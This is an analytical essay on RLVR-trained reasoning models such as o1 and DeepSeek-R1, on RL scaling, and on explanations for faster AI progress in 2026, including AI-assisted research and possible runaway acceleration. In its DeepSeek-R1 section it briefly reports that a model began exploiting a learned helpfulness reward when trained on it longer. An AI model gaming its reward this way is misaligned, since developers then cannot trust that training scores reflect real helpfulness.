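The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct solution has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433, or −0.58. Training makes every token of the correct solution more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these advantages. An unhelpful step in the correct solution is reinforced as much as a useful one, but over thousands of problems the useful steps turn up more often in correct solutions.

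If three of the four solutions had been right, the wrong one would have had an advantage of −1.73 and each right one 0.58, so the rarer result has the stronger effect. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Learning therefore depends on how often the model can already solve the problem. A model that solves it once in a hundred attempts has a 15% chance of at least one success in a group of 16. If it solves it once in a million attempts, the chance is 0.0016%.

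DeepSeek used this method, called group relative policy optimisation, to train the model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The full version also limits how far one update can change the probabilities and, like RLHF, penalises drift from a reference model.

### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model to reach the public, on 12 September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), its earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a 15-question exam for the best high-school mathematicians in the United States. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74%. Its accuracy rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning and more time spent reasoning before each answer.

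The announcement gave few details of the method, and o1 and GPT-4o may have differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The gains also varied by task. People preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o by a large margin for programming, data analysis and mathematics, but not for some writing tasks.

DeepSeek's experiment in January 2025 was much more informative. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first training it on worked examples of reasoning. It rewarded the model only for correct answers and for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 32 problems with 16 solutions per problem, so the resulting model, R1-Zero, learned from about 5.3 million solutions. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or to 86.7% when the most common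 of several answers to each problem was counted.

R1-Zero's solutions grew longer during training, although DeepSeek did not reward length, and the model began to recheck its work and try other approaches. When DeepSeek doubled the length limit to 65,536 tokens late in training, both the score and the length of the answers jumped. Some of the improvement therefore came from using more computation per answer.

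DeepSeek had left out human examples because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model found, a view very close to Sutton's argument. It put some back for the finished product, R1, because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek began R1's training with thousands of readable examples and added a reward for sticking to one language, which slightly lowered performance. DeepSeek also used a learned reward for general helpfulness, but only in the last 400 steps of training, because the model started to exploit it when trained on it for longer.

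### Whether RLVR teaches anything new

A score of 77.9% on one attempt doesn't show whether the base model could already solve those problems occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving base models many attempts. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems solved in at least one of k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving a problem within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

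An invented example with two problems shows how training can raise the score on one attempt and lower it on many.

| | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | pass@1 | pass@14 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 5% | 5% | 51% | Nearly 100% |
| After training | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models on one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. This happened in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with several families of open models. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. In another run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1%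 to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

Lucky guesses could explain some of this. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest AIME problems it had solved. Five of the six clear cases had at least one sound derivation. The same crossing appeared in the coding results, where it is nearly impossible to guess a program that passes a full set of tests.

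"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" concluded that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already produce, but makes it lose some others. Distillation from a stronger model did extend the range of problems a model could solve. The paper limited its claim to current methods and left open whether much longer training would change the result.

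One reply is that pass@k overstates how useful the base model is, because someone who asks a question usually has no program to pick the one correct answer out of 256. Errors also compound over many steps. If a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right half the time, it will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts, so even its pass@256 is only about 0.02%. If training raises the success rate to 95% per step, the model will solve the problem 36% of the time. The base model could already do each step some of the time, but for practical purposes the ability to solve the whole problem is new.

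Other researchers found problems that base models could not solve at all within a realistic number of attempts:

- In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the puzzles in one family with 128 attempts each. After reinforcement learning in several stages, it solved all 100 of the test puzzles.
- *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) used mazes shown as pictures. The base model failed on every maze of five or more steps, or two or more turns, even with 512 attempts. The trained version solved about 10% of the two-turn mazes.

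These tasks are narrow and probably unlike most of what the models saw in pretraining, which may be why the results differ from Yue and colleagues'. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) describes the view that base models do better at large k only in areas where pretraining was already good, such as ordinary mathematics. In its own experiments, however, the usual training recipe mostly preserved the range of problems a model could solve, both in mathematics and in other areas.

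The formula for RLHF implied that an answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero, and much the same reasoning applies to RLVR. But all of a language model's answers depend on the same parameters, so practice on easy puzzles can make the solution to a hard one likely enough to appear in a group of 16, and RLVR can then reinforce it.

Later studies found gains and losses in the same training run. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that some became solvable while a growing number of others stopped being solvable. The total number of solvable problems can therefore fall even as the model learns to solve new ones. Training only on the hardest problems raised pass@256 above the base model's, while training on easier ones could lower it. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) adds that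 the range of solvable problems may narrow early in training and widen later, which would help explain why short academic experiments look worse than R1-Zero's long run. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) still found that current methods can destroy abilities the base model had.

Yue and colleagues were probably right about the models they tested, but their conclusion doesn't hold for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in general. RLVR mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, and it can extend them when the training problems are hard but not impossible for the model.

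### Whether the gains are predictable

Pretraining had scaling laws by 2020, while developers of reasoning models had little to go on except experience. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time to look for a similar rule. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

score = r₀ + (A − r₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here r₀ is the score before reinforcement learning, C is the compute spent on it, and A is the score's ceiling. C_mid is the compute needed for half the total gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. In a run of 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the early part closely predicted the rest.

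The formula also shows why a short test can pick the wrong method. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two methods both start at 20% and have B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 60% and gets halfway there after 5,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 80% but takes 20,000 GPU-hours to get halfway. After 10,000 hours the first leads by 47% to 40%. They are tied at 25,000 hours, and after 100,000 the second leads by 70% to 58%.

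The middle of such a curve is almost straight when compute is on a logarithmic scale, so it is easy to mistake for the steady gains that OpenAI and Amodei reported. The difference matters for Sutton's argument, because a method with a ceiling doesn't keep improving with computation alone. Developers can raise the ceiling, though. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (first posted in 2024) reports that longer answers and larger batches raised it but slowed early progress. The biggest improvement came from a larger model, which matched and then passed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. RLVR therefore adds to the value of pretraining instead of replacing it.

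### The faster trend since 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

The two trend lines give a rough measure of the shift. When o1's early version came out, the line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points above the old trend, or about nine months of progress at the old rate. If the old trend had continued until June 2026, the gap would have been about 18 points, or nearly three years of progress. About a quarter of that gap was there at the start, and the rest built up as developers improved and scaled the new models, so a measurement in late 2024 would have missed most of it.

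RLVR can't be credited with all 18 points. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) points out that developers began to use more reinforcement learning, more computation per answer and visible reasoning within the same few months. The date of the change is also uncertain. An earlier Epoch AI analysis put it in April 2024, five months before o1, but it is hard to date a change exactly with so few models.

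The acceleration may also be narrower than the index suggests. Epoch AI found it in three of four measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers. The fourth, WeirdML, gives models five attempts to write working code without outside tools. It showed no acceleration, but had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Epoch AI also estimated the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning and found evidence of a very large improvement on some benchmarks. But one model's gain was four times as high on practice AIME problems as on a set of difficult science questions, and there was probably no gain on some tasks.

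A separate measure shows a smaller change. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of software task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a person would need. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) calculated that this length was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 210 days historically, which is roughly 50% faster. He had thought that much larger reinforcement learning runs might cause a sudden jump, but none had.

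### One speed-up per company

If RLVR caused the acceleration, companies that adopted it at different times should have sped up at different times. In November 2026 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that they did. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and the whole frontier seemed to accelerate because OpenAI was leading it. Anthropic's rate of improvement did not change that year. It roughly doubled in late 2025, and Anthropic then caught up.

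Many people had attributed the second speed-up to AI doing AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR report that found Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled since October 2025 and attributed most of the increase to this cause. nostalgebraist objects that each company has doubled its speed once, rather than the frontier doubling its speed twice, and that nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, when the agents weren't good enough. The simpler explanation is that Anthropic was late to train with reinforcement learning on a large scale.

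Epoch AI's scores support the part about Anthropic. Its best models gained about 12 points a year from Claude 2 in July 2023 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then about 22 a year until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. OpenAI's rate appears to have much more than doubled, from about 2 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4o to about 16 between o1-mini and GPT-5.5 Pro. These rates depend heavily on which models one picks, and GPT-4's score has a 90% interval of more than nine points.

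Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, well before the company's trend changed, which is awkward for nostalgebraist's argument. The argument works only if the amount of reinforcement learning matters more than the date of adoption. That is plausible, given how much of the frontier's gain came after the initial jump, but outsiders can't check it without knowing how much compute each company used. A third company's record would help. If that company sped up once, soon after its own first large reinforcement learning runs and while its rivals' trends didn't change, the change would be hard to attribute to better coding agents, since everyone can use them.

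### Progress with the base model held fixed

Another way to separate the effect of post-training from that of pretraining is to compare models whose base models predict text equally well. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 30 November 2026) does this for 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. They were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and have 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the pretraining loss, so lower perplexity means better predictions.

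Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its base model's log-perplexity and its release date. Between two models whose base models had the same perplexity, the one released a year later scored 6.9 points higher on average. The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year overall, so improvement at fixed perplexity was 52% as fast, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. The result hardly changed when he measured perplexity on web text instead of code.

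He was responding to OpenAI's proposal to slow AI development by limiting perplexity. If open-weight models are a good guide to the leading companies' models, an assumption he doubts, such a limit would at most halve the speed of progress.

The estimate also puts a rough upper limit of 6.9 points a year on RLVR's contribution, because that figure includes every improvement made after pretraining, such as distillation from stronger models, better examples and more computation per answer. Subtracting it from 13.3 leaves 6.4 points a year for better base models, which is close to the 6 points a year that the frontier gained before reasoning models. This could mean that pretraining kept improving at its usual rate while reasoning added about as much again. It could also be a coincidence, since the two figures describe different groups of models and the older one includes some post-training.

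### A new paradigm or an old one used late

Most of RLVR's components already existed. RLHF had applied reinforcement learning to language models, and asking a model to reason step by step had become common in 2022. ARC Prize described o1 as using step-by-step reasoning in training as well as when answering, and found only modest gains on its puzzles.

The ideas behind RLVR were old, but they had lacked a base model good enough to succeed sometimes. *The Invisible Leash* remarks that RLVR would be unlikely to produce advanced reasoning in GPT-2. AlexNet's basic design was also decades old, so anyone who calls 2012 a paradigm shift can't consistently dismiss RLVR on those grounds. RLVR meets the working definition because it gave developers a new training signal and something new to scale, and most leading work had adopted it by 2025.

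RLVR also fits the bitter lesson better than RLHF does. A computer can produce and check millions of solutions without a human judge, and R1-Zero learned to reason at length without human examples. But people wrote the problems, the answer keys and most of the text behind the base model, so RLVR is weaker support for Sutton's preference for learning from experience alone.

The best argument for a lower count is that RLHF and RLVR are both reinforcement learning on top of a pretrained model, and so are versions of the same change. Counting them as one leaves four shifts since 2012 instead of five, which lowers the estimated chance of another within three years from 66% to 58%. If the 2012 shift is left out, the estimate falls from 58% to 49%. Counting them separately seems better because they improved different things. RLHF barely changed GPT-4's exam results, while RLVR raised R1-Zero's AIME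 score by 62 points.

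## What explains the faster progress of 2026

Reasoning models raised benchmark scores in 2024 and 2025 although their base models were improving slowly. In 2026 the base models began to improve much faster too. A new method, larger training runs or AI systems that help with research could each have caused this, and the companies have published too little for outsiders to tell which.

### The loss records of OpenAI and Anthropic

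On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the log-perplexity of the company's base models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). OpenAI tested every model on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. Pachocki argues that most AI techniques use abilities that come from a simpler process, training a network to predict a very large body of data. He therefore thinks progress at prediction is the key to understanding how AI advances.

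Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss of OpenAI's models changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, except for GPT-4.5, which was a larger model. The loss fell steeply from GPT-5.3 onward. GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904, GPT-6.2 Astra has 0.761, and a model that OpenAI had not released by November has 0.732. GPT-4o's perplexity was 2.5, which means it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens. The unreleased model's perplexity is 2.1.

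Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these figures for METR, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a factor of four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). At the old rate, the fall from GPT-4o's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's would have taken six and a half years.

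Scaling laws suggest a slowdown instead, because each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before. For the loss to fall seven times as fast on a fixed scaling law, the yearly growth factor of compute must rise to at least its seventh power. If compute had been growing tenfold a year, it would have to grow ten-million-fold in a year, which is impossible. If it had been growing only 1.5-fold, it would have to grow 17-fold, which a company could manage for a year with better methods and a larger run. The acceleration is therefore less strange if OpenAI's pretraining had been growing slowly beforehand.

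Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to OpenAI's figures on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he welcomed the figures but warned that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports the losses in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023. Three Sonnet models between June 2024 and February 2025 all had a loss of 0.279, Mythos Preview reached 0.250 in April 2026, and an unreleased model reached 0.225 in November.

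Anthropic's rate roughly doubled, from about 0.020 a year until April 2026 to 0.043 a year after that. The second figure is probably too high because it relies on an unreleased model, which appears on the graph earlier than it would have if Anthropic had waited to release it.

The two companies used different test data, so their losses are not directly comparable, but the percentage changes can be compared roughly. OpenAI's loss fell by 16% from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's fell by 15% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month after GPT-4o, to Fable 5.2. The two companies seem to have made similar improvements, but Anthropic's was spread over two and a half years, while most of OpenAI's came in one year.

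### Why the capability indices disagree

If better prediction makes models more capable, a sharp break in loss should produce a break in capability. Techkoll reports that METR found no capability break at the corresponding time, either in the Epoch Capabilities Index or in METR's own index, which it uses in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

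OpenAI's earlier models show how much the two measures can differ. The last column gives scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, as 机器之心 reports them.

| Model | Base-model loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss barely changed. It also rose from 130 to 140.5 across Anthropic's three Sonnet models with the same loss. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the score rose by 27 points and the loss fell by 0.141.

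In a note of 5 December, three METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use many output tokens. A model that plans, checks its work and corrects mistakes can score higher on benchmarks without predicting individual tokens better. Models can write at length on both indices, so the scores reflect this skill as well as the quality of the base model. If so, OpenAI's progress would have come mostly from better use of tokens until 2025 and more from better base models in 2026, with total progress continuing at a similar rate throughout.

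This hypothesis is plausible and fits the table. But gains from pretraining and reinforcement learning should add together, so if reinforcement learning had kept adding as much in 2026 as it did in 2025, the index should have risen faster when pretraining improved. Either reinforcement learning has been adding less, or a fall in loss raises the index by fewer points than one might expect.

### Telling the explanations apart

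At least five explanations could account for the break in OpenAI's loss, and they predict different things.

| Explanation | What should follow if it is right |
|---|---|
| A new pretraining idea | Loss is lower than before at the same compute, and rivals' losses drop when they find or copy the idea |
| Two years of small improvements, released together in a larger run | Loss falls fast for a few models and then returns to a slower trend |
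| More training compute | Plotted against compute, the new models lie on the old curve |
| AI doing the research | Progress keeps speeding up as AI improves, in post-training as well, at every company with good research agents |
| An artefact of the measure | The break disappears on other text or with a corrected calculation |

The artefact theory has some basis. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the graph doesn't correct for this. Suppose a model's total loss on a passage is 27. If the tokenizer splits the passage into 30 tokens, the average loss per token is 0.9. If it splits the passage into 27 longer tokens, the average is 1.0, although the model predicts the passage equally well. The change could therefore have hidden some real progress in 2024 and made the early part of the curve too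 flat.

The tokenizer change can't explain a steep fall two years later, unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the graph's shape may be an artefact for other reasons, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. Code is also a narrow test. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, mentions that developers adjust the share of code in the training data, and raising it would lower the loss on code without necessarily helping elsewhere. The best evidence against an artefact is that Anthropic's curve also steepened in 2026, though less clearly and on different data.

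Raschka would like to see the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would be the quickest way to test whether OpenAI simply used more compute. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, says that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a company could stay at the frontier without ever using more than that in a single run. These statements show that huge runs aren't necessary, but they don't show how fast Anthropic's runs have grown.

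The simplest explanation for OpenAI's faster progress is that it released a backlog of research improvements, as the pseudonymous writer gw proposes in *gw's Shortform* (2026). OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, and five or six months passed between Spud and the base model that gw thinks became GPT-6.2 Astra. So OpenAI would have had time to fix its pretraining problems, apply the improvements it had saved up, and then increase the scale in a few overlapping steps. gw doesn't insist that this is true, but treats it as the default hypothesis unless another explains the progress better.

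It does explain the long flat stretch, which the other explanations mostly don't address, and why Anthropic's curve bent less. It also predicts that the fall will soon slow down, but so far it hasn't. OpenAI's unreleased model improved on GPT-6.2 Astra by 0.029, more than a year's progress at the old rate. One more model isn't enough to settle the question, especially if OpenAI is still increasing the scale.

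The public record can be explained without a single new pretraining idea, although OpenAI could easily have one that it keeps secret. Even a graph of loss against compute wouldn't settle the question. Gundlach and colleagues found that methods such as the transformer help more as compute grows, so a company that resumes scaling after a two-year pause also gains more from methods it already had. Its new models would do better than a constant gain predicts, which would look like the effect of a new method. To find out whether there was one, OpenAI would have to train a model with the old recipe at the new scale, which would take another very large run.

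### AI's share of the acceleration at Anthropic

Anthropic's progress has a different leading explanation, which is that AI is speeding up its research. The company let a small METR team study whether this was true for 11 weeks, from August to October 2026. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team reviewed internal scores of released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

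The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors were probably more important in late 2025.

Both numbers are uncertain. Lorica reports that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The 80% figure is even harder to assess because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations even for people who could read it.

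In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), another pseudonymous writer had Claude redraw the published graph in several ways. The data also fit a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. dprkay suspects that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and doubled only recently. The post also lists causes other than AI. The number of researchers may be growing by a factor of 1.5 to 2 each year, and one Anthropic researcher favored an explanation unrelated to AI, which the company redacted. nostalgebraist proposes another such cause, that Anthropic was late to scale up reinforcement learning.

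The 80% estimate also implies a very large effect on individual researchers. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who did not work on the assessment, explains why in three steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

1. Capability grows through better methods and through more training compute. If methods supplied half of the old growth and compute stays on its old course, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. If they supplied two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.
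2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, labour must rise by the square of the desired speed-up. Cotra uses a speed-up of 2 to 3, which gives 4 to 9 times the labour.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed keeps rising. She guesses that it is now about ten times the old amount.

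Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is surprisingly close to the calculated figure. But people are poor judges of how much faster a tool makes them, and the calculation assumes that AI caused the doubling, which is what METR's report was meant to establish.

Karthik Tadepalli attacks the second step. In Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, he argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

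software progress ∝ labour^0.55 · research compute^0.45

A company needs 3.5 times as much labour to double progress through labour alone. If research compute grows in step with labour, doubling both is enough. Labour then accounts for 55% of the gain, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half.

METR's finding about training compute doesn't resolve this, because the compute used to train a finished model is separate from the compute researchers use to test ideas. Tadepalli's weak point is that he infers the growth in research compute from Anthropic's incentives. There is also a dispute about causes. If Anthropic bought more research compute because AI had made its researchers faster, then AI caused that spending too. Tadepalli's figure is more useful to a regulator who wants to know what would happen if research compute stopped growing, and METR's is more useful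 to someone who wants to know what would happen without the AI.

"More compute" and "AI doing the research" also overlap because AI that does research uses compute. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. A company that adds AI labour is using computation to produce ideas, which is as good an example of Sutton's lesson as search or learning.

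### What AI can do in research

Direct tests of research skill avoid some of these problems. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that when researchers gave OpenAI's agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 23% without help in March and 46% in October. Success ranged by type of work from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so the figures may reflect their choices as much as the agents' abilities. If researchers are now handing over harder tasks, the agents have improved more than the figures show.

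*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested how well models judge which experiments to run, a skill people have often expected AI to learn last. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions for eight open-ended AI research tasks. The same coding agent did all the programming, so the models' programming skill could not decide the result. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by 24 recruited experts. That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

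In Greenblatt's formula, using research compute 2.3 times as efficiently would speed up progress by a factor of 2.3^0.45, or about 1.45, before counting any extra labour. This assumes that the advantage also holds in a company's real research, where experiments are larger and the best staff may be better than the recruited experts.

The tests make it credible that AI contributed substantially to Anthropic's progress in 2026. This explanation fits OpenAI's break in February less well, because its agents could still complete fewer than a quarter of the two-to-four-hour tasks in March.

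### Whether faster research feeds on itself

AI that improves AI research could make progress accelerate on its own. Whether it does depends largely on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Efficiency here means compute-equivalent gain.

Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. When their software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many systems, so research effort doubles. But ideas get harder to find, and each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long as the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

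| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | Progress slows down |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | Growth stays exponential |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | Progress speeds up until something else limits it |

The need to run experiments makes the condition stricter. If doubling the AI workforce on fixed hardware multiplies research effort by only 2^0.55, or about 1.46, as in Greenblatt's formula, then r has to exceed about 1.8 for progress to speed up. Better methods might lower that threshold by reducing the compute experiments need, as TasteVal suggests they can.

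Tom Davidson considers how scale-dependent innovations affect the argument. Researchers estimate r from past progress, which happened while compute was growing. Some of the measured gain came from methods that became more valuable only because companies used them in larger runs. That gain would be missing if compute were fixed, so the historical estimate of r is too high for that case.

In Davidson's invented company, methods improved by a factor of 3.3 by one measure and 2.5 at constant compute. On a logarithmic scale, 2.5 is 76% of 3.3. Multiplying an estimated r of 1.2 by 76% lowers it to 0.91, and in the simple model each doubling would then take 7% longer than the last instead of 11% less time. An r of 2 would fall only to 1.5, and progress would still accelerate. Davidson concludes that scale-dependent innovations weaken the case for a runaway acceleration only a little. That is reasonable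 if r is well above the threshold. If r is close to it, a correction of this size could determine whether progress accelerates, and nobody has measured r accurately enough to rule that out.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett catalogued 36 pretraining innovations in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute their inventors used. Half would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or on hardware no more powerful than eight H100 chips. But among innovations that used substantial resources, the compute needed doubled every year.

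So automated researchers could probably find many improvements without much hardware. But Barnett's count gives a small change to normalisation the same weight as a much larger idea, and the few innovations that matter most might have been among those that took a lot of compute to discover. The transformer took little, since the run that matched the best earlier translation system used less than a hundred-thousandth of Chinchilla's compute. Even so, an idea that takes little compute to discover can need enormous runs before it is worth very much.

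### Whether paradigm shifts will come more often

Most of the evidence for automated research concerns improvement within existing methods. An agent that completes a three-hour task or picks an efficient experiment is doing what Kuhn called normal science. Automation may help most with improving training data. Patel and Han cite Greenblatt's observation that researchers can test such improvements by training models on different data and comparing the results, which is easy to automate. Patel and Han also found that data contributed more than model design to the efficiency of small models, so automation could speed up pretraining a great deal without changing the method.

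Pachocki wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it has in mathematics. The comparison is encouraging in that AI has solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for over a century. But a proof is finished once a computer has checked it, whereas a new training method has to be tested at large scale, using chips that are also needed for other work.

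The earlier Poisson estimate gives a rough idea of how much faster research could raise the chance of another paradigm shift. Leaving out the 2012 shift, the estimated chance was 58% within three years. If shifts arrive in proportion to the pace of progress, and the whole field moves at twice its old speed, three years count as six and the chance rises to 80%. With METR's lower figure of 1.4 times the old speed, it is 69%.

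That proportionality is doubtful. Lu and colleagues found that researchers concentrate on each breakthrough and explore fewer alternatives. AI agents could make this worse if most of them come from a few similar models and work on whatever their employers already sell. But they could also widen the search, because an agent has no career to protect and a company can assign a thousand of them to an unfashionable idea. Sutton's candidate, learning from continuous experience, would be a good idea to assign them to, since it has few researchers and no scaling curves.
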